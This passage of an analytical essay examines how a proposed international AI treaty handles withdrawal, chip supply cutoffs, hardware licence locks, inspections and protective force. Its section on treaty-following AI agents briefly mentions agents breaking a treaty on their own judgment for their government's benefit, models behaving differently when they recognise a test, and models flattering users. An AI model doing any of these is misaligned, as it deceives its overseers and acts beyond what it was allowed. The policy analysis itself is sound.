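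Article XV also does not make withdrawal conditional on giving up the chips. A state could keep its clusters, wait out the year and leave. That would violate the treaty, but the other members would then be complaining about a past breach by a former member, as they were with North Korea. The drafters could let withdrawal take effect only after the other members certify that the state has given up its chips, but those members could then keep the state in the treaty forever by refusing to certify.

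Certification is hardest when the departing state sits on the council. Article XV does not take away its seat, and the council decides by consensus. If the United States gave notice, it could apparently block the choice of a custodian for its chips or any finding that it had violated the treaty. China would then face roughly the problem that governments have had with permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto action against themselves.

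The withdrawal article imposes the same terms on a state injured by a violation as on a state accused of one. Suppose the United States became convinced that China was secretly training a banned model, and gave notice of withdrawal because it could not prove this. It would have to spend the next year giving up its own chips while China kept the secret project. The supreme-interests wording allows a state to withdraw in an emergency, but doing so would leave the state less able to deal with the emergency. A government in that position would probably ignore the procedure or attack the suspected site.

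### Whether a great power would sign it

Critics of the draft doubt that any superpower would permanently give an international body power over its most important technology. They point out that the Soviet Union refused a comparable American plan for nuclear weapons after the Second World War. One of the drafters has replied that the withdrawal terms would need a lot of negotiation and that he has little confidence in the details. But he expects leaders to consider the treaty only once they are seriously worried about superintelligence. Members would then be denying chips to outsiders, so a country that stayed out would probably have none, while one that joined could run existing AI models.

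This reply works for most countries but not for the United States and China, which matter most. The coalition could deny chips to Brazil or India, but it would not exist until the United States and China had both joined. The United States also has a strong position in the supply chain, since the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. Each of the two countries would have to accept the exit terms because it feared superintelligence, including its own, more than being unable to leave.

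MIRI suggests that governments work toward the draft in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Negotiations on verifiable limits would come after that. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one measure from the second stage, so on this path a treaty with a withdrawal clause is still far off.

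### Finke's five-year agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, assumes a less demanding treaty. China and the NATO countries would cap the computing power used to train a model, but they could not switch off each other's chips, and reputation would be the main reason to comply. Some countries outside the agreement could also develop frontier AI, though less capably.

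Finke's agreement would last five years. In that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The organization is modeled on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke's agreement would instead start with limits and leave the terms for lifting them until later.

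The end date lets any member leave without giving a reason, by refusing the extension. The limits could also lapse without a replacement, as New START's did. Finke worries that companies confident that the agreement would end would spend its final years preparing for a burst of development.

A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The notice period should leave members time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre would take 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre took about four. Finke chooses four months, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements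 studied by Koremenos and Nau.

Few treaties base their notice period on the technology they regulate, and the negotiators of the NPT and the test ban seem not to have tried. A notice period based on the technology can go out of date. Finke notes that builders may get faster, especially if the cap is low enough for a smaller data centre to reach.

### Doing without a withdrawal clause

If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. Finke cites the controversial withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval treaty is an odd example, because it had an exit clause. A member could end the treaty with two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Because members could not leave early, the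 example mainly supports a long minimum term.

Finke's appendix on earlier treaties also contains errors. It gives the NPT's notice period as six months, although Article X.1 sets it at three, and lists Japan as giving notice after 24 years, although the naval treaty lasted only from 1923 to 1936. The NPT error makes four months look shorter than the best-known precedent when it is longer, but it does not affect the recommendation, which is based on construction times.

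Without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention's presumption against withdrawal would apply. Finke suggests that the rise of an outside competitor could then count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. That seems unlikely to work, because Article 62 requires the change to be unforeseen, and negotiators who considered outside competitors and still left out the clause could hardly claim that it was.

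### Twelve months or four

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, possibly two more |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | Four months |
| Extra duties before leaving | Give up or disable chip clusters and help certify the result | None |
| After leaving | Open to protective actions | No special terms |
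| Main danger | A member that leaves to race | An outsider that catches up |

The long notice period restrains a state that leaves in order to race, while the short one protects a state that has to respond to a non-party. The difference matters because, under the earlier model's timing condition, the notice period plus the remaining breakout time must exceed the time the other parties need to respond.

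This example again assumes that the other members need eight months to respond. It also assumes that building a data centre takes four months and that training a dangerous model takes another three. The last two columns below show how long the others have if the departing state follows the rules until its notice runs out. All the numbers except the construction time are invented.

| The state's position when it gives notice | Breakout time | With four months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
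|---|---|---|---|
| It must build a data centre | 7 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| It has a data centre | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| It has a data centre and stored model weights | 1 month | 5 months | 13 months |

Four months' notice is enough only if the withdrawing state has to build data centres before it can train. The United States and China already have large ones, so neither would need to. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States withdrew to race, China could give notice within days and be free to train at almost the same time, but it would start well behind.

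Twelve months' notice looks sufficient in all three rows, but only if the state keeps the rules during that time. If it starts secret training on the day it gives notice, the others have only the breakout time, which is less than eight months in every row. Inspections during the notice period therefore matter more than its length, as does the order of events. Article XV sets no schedule for giving up chips within the 12 months, so a state could keep its clusters until the last month and use them for the other eleven. The treaty should require the state to give up its chips first.

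### Stored weights and better algorithms

Removing chips lengthens breakout time only if the state cannot make up for the loss in other ways. *Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training. The draft partly addresses this by setting a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. Inspectors can count chips as they leave the country, but weights fit on a few hard drives, and inspectors cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. Article XV names chips and chip-making machines but not weights, which are covered only by the general duty to certify that the state cannot build dangerous AI.

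Stored models could also help a departing state with the research itself. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance progress toward superintelligence much. Models have since improved greatly and now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a stored copy would be more useful to it now.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that. Sixteen of them, about the most the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If new algorithms cut the computing needed for an equally capable model to a tenth, the same cluster could train it in six months. The draft bans research of this kind, but a state that withdrew would no longer be bound by the ban, and its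 scientists would keep their expertise.

### When the threat comes from outside

A long notice period works badly in Finke's scenario. If an outsider builds a data centre in four months and a member gives notice on the day construction starts, a four-month notice period frees the member just as the outsider can begin training. A 12-month period gives the outsider an eight-month head start, and under Article XV the member would also have given up its chips. Even with a four-month period, a member that detects the construction two months late is not free until two months after the outsider starts training.

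Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would keep chips from countries outside the coalition and, as a last resort, attack those countries' AI projects, so no member would need to withdraw to keep up. Finke, by contrast, assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. Each proposal's notice period fits its own assumptions, and a treaty with the 12-month period but without the chip controls would leave its members exposed.

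A treaty could also set a notice period of four months if the technical body confirmed that an outsider was building a data centre large enough to reach the cap, and 12 months otherwise. This would be easier to apply than separate periods for violators and their victims, since satellites can detect a large data centre and its power supply. It would be harder to tell what the chips inside were being used for, and a member that wanted to race would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

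## Making departure from an AI treaty costly through chips and supply

Article XV relies on a departing state to give up its chips. A state that left in order to race would probably refuse. Other proposals would reduce the departing state's computing power without its help. The remaining members could stop selling it chips, stop renewing licences that its chips need to run, shut down its clusters remotely, or have host countries seize its data centres abroad. Governments already know how to cut off supplies, but doing so takes years to have much effect. A remote shutdown would take minutes, though it depends on tamper-resistant hardware that is still in development.

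### Selling chips and equipment only to members

Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, every sale of AI chips or of the machines that make them needs authorization from the treaty's technical body. The body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chip-making machines would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, which would consider how likely the buyer was to withdraw. The draft is stricter about machines because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. Without the stricter rule, a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry with the other members' help, and leave.

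Giving notice would have very little immediate effect. The state would remain a member for another 12 months, and Article VI's presumption in favour of selling it chips would still apply, even though Article XV requires it to hand over its clusters in the same year. The drafters could fix this by reversing the presumption as soon as a member gives notice. Once sales stopped, the state would lose computing power only as its existing chips failed.

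Only a few governments would have to act. The key companies are Nvidia in the United States; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors; and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use.

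The United States already restricts sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to dozens of countries, so a shared list of banned buyers would require no new technology. Keeping the list in force would be harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that shared export controls can last if a member later decides to break them.

Article VI also lets the Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The limit would allow members to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to build up a stockpile before leaving. It would have to be in place years before any member gave notice of withdrawal, and either the United States or China could block it.

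### How fast a stock of chips runs down

Suppose a state has one million chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and refuses to surrender them. The other members stop all chip sales to it on the day it gives notice. The table shows how many chips still work if 10 or 25 percent of the remaining stock fails each year. The last column assumes that every chip needs a new licence every three months, that expiry dates are spread evenly, and that nobody renews the licences. All these numbers are invented.

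| Time since notice | No new supply, 10% fail a year | No new supply, 25% fail a year | Licences lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 991,000 | 976,000 | 667,000 |
| 3 months | 974,000 | 931,000 | 0 |
| 1 year | 900,000 | 750,000 | 0 |
| 3 years | 729,000 | 422,000 | 0 |
| 5 years | 590,000 | 237,000 | 0 |

At the speeds assumed earlier for an H100, a million chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations a day. They would pass the draft's training limit of 10^24 in about 42 minutes. If a dangerous model needed 3 × 10^27 operations, the state could train it in about three months and would lose less than 3 percent of its chips in that time at the lower failure rate. A supply cutoff therefore cannot stop a state with a large stock of chips from training one such model. The cutoff does limit how many the state can train over the following years, but a stockpile of spares would weaken that effect.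 With 300,000 spare chips, the state could replace all the chips that failed over three years at the lower rate.

The licensed state would get only about halfway through the same training run before its last chips stopped. But if it had renewed every licence the day before giving notice, it would have 90 days of full computing power, just enough to finish. With one-month licences it could complete about a third of the run at most. Licences therefore need to be much shorter than the time it takes to train a dangerous model.

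The MIRI team also expects chips outside the coalition to become obsolete as they age. That would probably happen more slowly under the draft than in today's market, because Article VIII restricts research on better AI chips.

### Licences that other states must renew

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until its operator obtains another key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes permissions that expire after a set time, such as three months, measured by a clock on the device. A time limit suits a treaty better, because a state with a set amount of computing could save it for a training run after leaving the treaty.

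When a member gives notice, the others stop signing licence renewals for its chips, which then run only until their current licences end. Nobody has to enter the country or win a vote. The treaty would have to let members stop renewing as soon as they receive the notice. If they had to continue for the whole 12-month notice period, the departing state would have a year to work on breaking the locks on its chips.

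The harder problem is deciding whose signatures a licence needs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no government could disable another's chips for political reasons. But then the United States or China could leave the treaty and keep licensing its own chips. If every major state had to sign, any one of them could threaten to shut down the others' chips. A majority rule among three states would let two of them do this to the third. Any rule that lets other states stop a great power's chips after it leaves also lets them do so while it is a member.

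A chip without a valid licence could switch to a restricted mode that still ran small jobs and approved models. Hospitals and businesses could then keep their AI services during a political dispute, so a threat to withhold licences would do less damage. Aarne and Petrie think this mode would be very hard to build into early versions.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could receive a simple licence lock within a year through an update to their firmware (built-in software). The H100 appears to have the necessary security features. However, such a lock is vulnerable to physical attack, and a departing state would have physical access to all its chips.

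A stronger design adds a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant case and disables the chip if someone tries to open the case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents this hardware as a substitute for a neutral institution that all the major powers trust, which would be extremely difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the hardware needs two to five years of development, although engineers might be able to design and test a version for existing chips in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and still expected them to take two to five years.

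### Shutdown switches and data centres abroad

In their notes on Article XV, Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters. Either country could then permanently shut down the other's clusters. A country that left the treaty would lose all its computing power on the day its rival used the switch.

A switch, unlike a licence, requires a government to decide to destroy something of great value, and its rival could respond within minutes with its own switch. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use a mutual veto over computing mainly as leverage in negotiations. Article VII of the draft includes a milder version that lets the Council remotely disable chips when it cannot verify that their owner is complying. Because the Council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China could use this power against the other.

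The simplest way to shut down AI chips today is to unplug them. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off by checking its power use or watching it on camera. These checks help a state prove that it has stopped, but they cannot force it to stop.

The notes also suggest putting important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the treaty. The host government could cut the power on the day the owner gave notice of withdrawal, and the owner would lose all its computing there within hours. Companies already rent computing in foreign data centres, so this requires no new technology, although building enough capacity abroad would take months or years.

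The arrangement would then depend on the host. A small country might not dare to seize American or Chinese property, and if it did, it would control a large AI cluster and need inspectors too. The owner would also be storing its model weights in a building that another government could enter, so it would probably keep its most sensitive work at home, where the host could not seize it.

### China's own chips

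China has the strongest alternative to foreign supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before American export controls. According to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), the controls delayed sales of its H200 chip, and by the time President Trump allowed them, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those figures as the two companies' shares of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese makers are likely to gain more.

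Huawei alone shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in those six months, according to market figures cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). If each had only a third of the computing power of an H100, together they would still equal about 190,000 H100s, nearly twice what the state in the example loses in a year at the lower failure rate. If China left the treaty and kept producing chips at that rate, its total computing power would continue to grow.

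These figures somewhat exaggerate China's independence. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia chips still dominate the training of China's most advanced models. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no country could make frontier chips entirely at home. Refusing to sell China chipmaking machines and parts would therefore probably hurt it more than refusing to sell finished chips, but the effect would be slow because its factories already have machines.

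Domestic production also weakens licence locks. A state could make chips without locks once inspectors had left its factories, then gradually replace its locked ones. Aarne and Petrie accept this but point out that a gradual exit gives the other members time to respond.

### Smuggling, stolen weights and broken locks

Smugglers could also supply a state that had left the treaty. Aarne and Petrie report that smuggling became widespread after the United States closed the loopholes in its chip controls in 2023. In the example, 100,000 smuggled chips would make up for the first year's failures at the lower rate. Export controls have no effect on a chip that has already crossed the border. Licences help because a smuggled chip still needs renewals, which the issuers can refuse for any chip missing from its registered location.

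Locks do even less to contain model weights. A thief might need to compromise only one chip to copy a powerful model, which a state could then run on hardware without locks. A state wouldn't need to steal many other models, because their developers have published the weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained more than their draft agreement would allow. But a state would still need chips to run any of these models, so losing chips would limit how many copies it could use and how much further training it could do.

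The most dangerous possibility is a software flaw in the lock. Technicians opening chips one at a time would make slow progress, but a state that found such a flaw could unlock its whole stock at once while its rivals' chips stayed locked. It could even refuse to renew everyone else's licences and become the only country with working AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie think this risk might make the major powers reject binding locks. They expect an agreement to be more stable if the hardware only verifies what members do and leaves their chips usable, since everyone could then respond quickly to a violation. But a member that left openly would keep all its computing power.

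One partial remedy is to give each chip two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and have the chip shut down if they disagree. Another is for inspectors to test a random sample of new chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

### Supplier countries and mutual dependence

Leaving would harm some members much more than others. A country with no chip industry would lose its only source of supply. China's own factories would partly protect it. The United States would lose the least, because punishing it would require Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cut off an ally that helps to defend them. They would be much more willing to cut off China. Demands to return nuclear supplies similarly put the most pressure on countries that depend on imports.

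Aarne and Petrie propose making the dependence mutual. Members could deliberately spread chip production across countries so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. China and the United States, for example, might each make a component essential to the other's chips, so either would lose its supply by leaving. The same could apply to the locks, with each bloc building the tamper-resistant cases for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the processor that checks licences, because a rival could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to disable the chips.

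Mutual dependence would make the penalty for leaving fairer, but recent events make it look unlikely. China has responded to American controls by reducing its dependence, and the plan would work only if it stopped. A government that fears a rival could shut off its chips has a strong reason to make its own, even if they are worse. A cutoff would also hurt the remaining members, since each would lose the components that the departing state used to supply.

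### Whether states would still join

States may avoid joining a treaty if they would lose a lot by leaving it. In the earlier model, a penalty of 8 kept a member in the treaty but would have deterred a new one. The prospect of losing benefits that only members receive does not deter states from joining, because they would not have those benefits outside the treaty either.

In that model, staying out was worth 4 on average and membership was worth 3. Suppose the members raise the value of membership to 5 and set the penalty for leaving at 6. If the threat appears, leaving is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the state does better to stay and comply. It also does better to join, since joining is worth 5 and staying out is worth 4. The MIRI team proposes benefits of this kind, including access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Members could withdraw that access on the day a state left,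 without needing locks on the state's own chips.

Such benefits would mean less to a country that leads in AI and has plenty of computing power. Aarne and Petrie give a condition for when a state would rather cooperate than race, taking the value of cooperation as 1:

**value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1**

In the paper's main example, winning the race is worth 1.5, cooperating is worth 1, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A state should then cooperate if its chance of winning is below about 74 percent. The paper suggests that even a leader with an 80 percent chance might join, but with these numbers it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08. The leader would have to put the chance of catastrophe at about 17 percent or more, or receive concessions that made cooperating worth more than 1.08. The model also treats losing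 the race as no better than a catastrophe. If losing is less bad than that, racing becomes more attractive.

Chip locks would also make it harder for a state to leave in response to another's violation. If China secretly disabled its locks and the United States withdrew in response, American chips would stop when their licences expired, while Chinese chips kept running. An exception for injured states would probably need the accused government's agreement, because it is a signatory.

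Members could also phase in the penalty for leaving by putting locks only on new chips. In the example, with 10 percent of chips failing each year, 590,000 of the original million unlocked chips would still be working after five years. A government that regretted joining could leave early and keep most of its computing power, so signing would be less risky. But the penalty would be smallest in the treaty's first years, when members had the least experience of trusting one another.

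## Answering suspected cheating without leaving an AI treaty

The consequences of leaving a treaty are as severe for a member harmed by a violation as for the violator. A treaty with severe consequences for leaving therefore has to offer the harmed member a better remedy than withdrawal, and that remedy has to take effect before a withdrawal notice period would end.

The table shows one possible sequence of responses, with withdrawal last. The first two steps follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A state could skip steps, for example by going straight to suspension if the accused government refused to admit inspectors.

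| Step | Nearest precedent | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Chemical Weapons Convention, with a 10-day deadline | Familiar, but Russia called off a New START meeting on disputes in 2022 |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | Chemical Weapons Convention | No member requested one in the convention's first 20 years |
| Added monitoring | Extra inspections in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal | Iran accepted them in a bargain, not as a penalty |
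| Partial suspension of the matching limit | The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which let members exceed their limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them | Untested as a built-in answer to cheating by a member |
| Joint sanctions | UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran | Often late, and dependent on the permanent members |
| Withdrawal | The supreme-interests clause | Used several times |

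### Questions and inspections in the MIRI draft

Articles X to XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues cover disputes. Any member may notify another of a concern, copying the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter deadline because software developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

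The planned incident channel between the United States and China might give them a place to ask about suspected cheating. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November that the two countries would also share testing methods in their dialogue. But warning a rival about an accident is easier than answering an accusation, and the plan as reported sets no deadline for answers.

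If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the council for help and request a challenge inspection. Once the council calls for one, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave. A search might find a hard drive containing model weights, but it would not stop someone from sending a copy over a network.

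Both governments must approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the treaty. Each country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

If the council decided immediately, inspectors could reach a site about a week after the first notice. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before acting alone.

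### How the accused could block an inspection

The council decides by consensus, and its two initial members are the United States and China, so inspectors could visit a suspected site in either country only with that country's consent. The procedure would still work against countries outside the council, such as Brazil or France.

The draft treaty includes measures that could reveal a secret project, although they would not get inspectors into the building. The United States and China each run their own verification programme, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. Members must also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

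Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its vote. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to the convention. If the accuser abused the procedure, the council can later consider making it pay some of the cost.

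This rule would not work in a two-member council, because nobody would be left to vote. Even with five members, stopping an inspection would take four votes, but only three members could vote. The council would need at least eight members before it could block an abusive request. With fewer, every request would go ahead, and the main protection against harassment would be the limit of 20 inspections a year. That might still be better than letting the accused member decide whether an inspection happens.

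Later steps could also take effect unless someone stopped them, as the return of UN sanctions on Iran did in 2025. For example, extra monitoring could begin automatically when a government refused an inspection and continue unless a majority of the uninvolved members voted to end it. The MIRI draft does something similar for technical rules. The head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

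The United States and China might reject all this, since each would lose the power to keep inspectors out of its own sites, though each would gain access to the other's. A government could still turn inspectors away, as North Korea did in 1993, but everyone could see that violation, and the accuser would not have to prove what was happening inside.

States may also fail to use a procedure that is easy to start. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria without first requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested one instead, and questions the choice of one target. Governments may decide against a request because it could expose their intelligence sources, or because inspectors might find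 nothing.

### Suspending one limit and keeping the rest

The draft's articles on disputes and withdrawal do not mention suspension. An injured member would have to rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention and would probably face the usual argument about whether a material breach had occurred. The treaty could avoid some of that argument by defining when a member may suspend a limit. If inspectors confirmed a violation, or the accused refused to admit them, the injured member could exceed the same limit by the same amount as the accused until inspectors certified that the violation had ended. It would still declare its chips and keep its own sites open to inspection.

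Suspending limits on AI training is harder to reverse than suspending data sharing. The United States could have resumed sharing the data it withheld under New START at any time, but a model trained during a suspension would still exist afterwards. A government that mainly fears losing a race has reason to match a rival's banned model, but one that agrees with Scher and colleagues that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it, has little reason to do so.

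It would be safer to begin by suspending limits that can be restored. For the first month, the injured member might be allowed to assemble chips and prepare a training run, but not to start it. The draft also allows a reversible form of pressure without a council vote. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side can refuse, so the United States could delay all of China's larger lawful training runs until a dispute ended. China could do the same, and neither measure would directly stop a secret run.

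*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a series of penalties loosely based on the IAEA's procedures. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body, and members could respond with export controls or by cutting off the violator's access to shared computing. If that body worked like the Security Council, it would have the same veto problem.

### Force as a last resort

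Under the MIRI draft, current members and countries that never joined can face the same "Protective Actions" as a former member. Article XII lets any member take these actions on credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. They range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, and they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council must come first. The acting state must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government.

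The council reviews each action afterwards. In a parallel version of the article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council also reports its review to a conference of all members.

Most treaties do not state such threats. Scher and colleagues include them because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what to expect. Putting the threat in writing also lets the treaty limit how states carry it out. Their precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These cases show that governments use force in this way, but not that it is lawful or effective. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors could no longer account for much of Iran's enriched uranium.

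The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorizes it or a state is defending itself. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but the case is much weaker for a training run that might lead to a dangerous system months later. If the two treaties conflict, the Charter prevails. Members might argue that they consented to Protective Actions by joining the treaty, but a country that never joined has not consented.

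A mistaken accusation could start a war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over banned weapons that turned out not to exist. Under Article XII the attacking state would judge its own evidence. The draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so evidence of a run slightly over the limit might be enough to justify an attack. The council's review would come after the attack, and an attacker with a seat on the council could block a finding against itself.

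Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified action. A nuclear-armed government whose data centre had just been bombed would probably not accept that the bombing was justified. Requiring a refused or failed inspection before any use of force would reduce the danger of a mistake but delay action by about a week. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

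### AI agents that follow treaties

Another proposal aims to prevent some violations. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and colleagues suggest that governments use AI agents designed to follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions, interpret them and estimate the risk of a violation. If the risk was too high, it would refuse.

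Maas and colleagues expect that building treaty limits into AI agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. It could also prevent violations that a government never ordered. Without such limits, an agent might break a treaty because it judged that this would help its government, and other countries would probably assume the government was responsible. For an AI treaty, the limits could also make a secret project harder to run, if the available agents refused to help with the research.

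But a government planning to cheat could use agents without the restriction. Its rivals would have to verify which agents it ran and whether they still followed the treaty, which would bring back much of the inspection problem. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that a violation inside a government's own networks, such as using agents to automate AI research, might take a long time to discover. They also consider today's agents too unreliable for the job, partly because some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

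The agents could also create new disputes. AI models tend to give answers that please their users, so American and Chinese agents might interpret the same clause in opposite ways. A treaty could name an arbitration body to settle such disputes, if both governments accepted its authority. Treaty-following agents would probably reduce accidental violations but would do little about a secret training run that a government had ordered.

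### One suspected training run under two treaties

Suppose China starts a secret training run on 1 March, using an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. At the speeds assumed earlier, the run passes the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within three days. It is due to finish on 27 May, after 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 times the limit. On 20 March, American intelligence notices unusual heat from the building. The second treaty combines the draft's deadlines with the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule.

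| Date | Treaty with only an exit clause | Treaty with the full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The United States gives notice of withdrawal | The United States asks China to explain |
| 25 March | No further step | China's explanation is due, and the United States requests an inspection |
| 27 March | No further step | China must have opened the site |
| 30 March | No further step | Inspectors finish, if they take the 84 hours the convention allows |
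| 27 May | The training run finishes | The run finishes only if China has kept inspectors out and other pressure has failed |
| 20 July | The withdrawal takes effect, with four months' notice | No withdrawal needed if the dispute is over |

Under the first treaty, the United States remains bound by the limits for almost eight weeks after the Chinese model is finished. With 12 months' notice, it would be bound until the following March. Giving notice also does not give inspectors access to the building, so the United States might end the treaty over a data centre that contained no AI chips.

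Under the second treaty, a false alarm is resolved on 30 March and causes some embarrassment. If the suspicion is correct and China admits the inspectors, they can have the cluster switched off when the run is about a third complete. By then the run has already reached ten times the limit, and China may have kept a copy of the partly trained model, so added monitoring would have to cover any cluster that could continue the training.

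If China refuses on 27 March, the United States can start a partial suspension and seek sanctions that week. It has two months to apply pressure before the run finishes, and it can still withdraw later. Neither measure is certain to stop the run, but the United States would keep its chips and its claim to inspect the site.

This timetable depends on the run taking months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that enforcement becomes harder as dangerous models need less computing, because more actors can break the rules. They call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years despite the treaty's ban on research that reduces the computing needed, the same cluster could train an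 equally capable model in less than ten days. The run would finish on 10 March, ten days before anyone noticed the heat.
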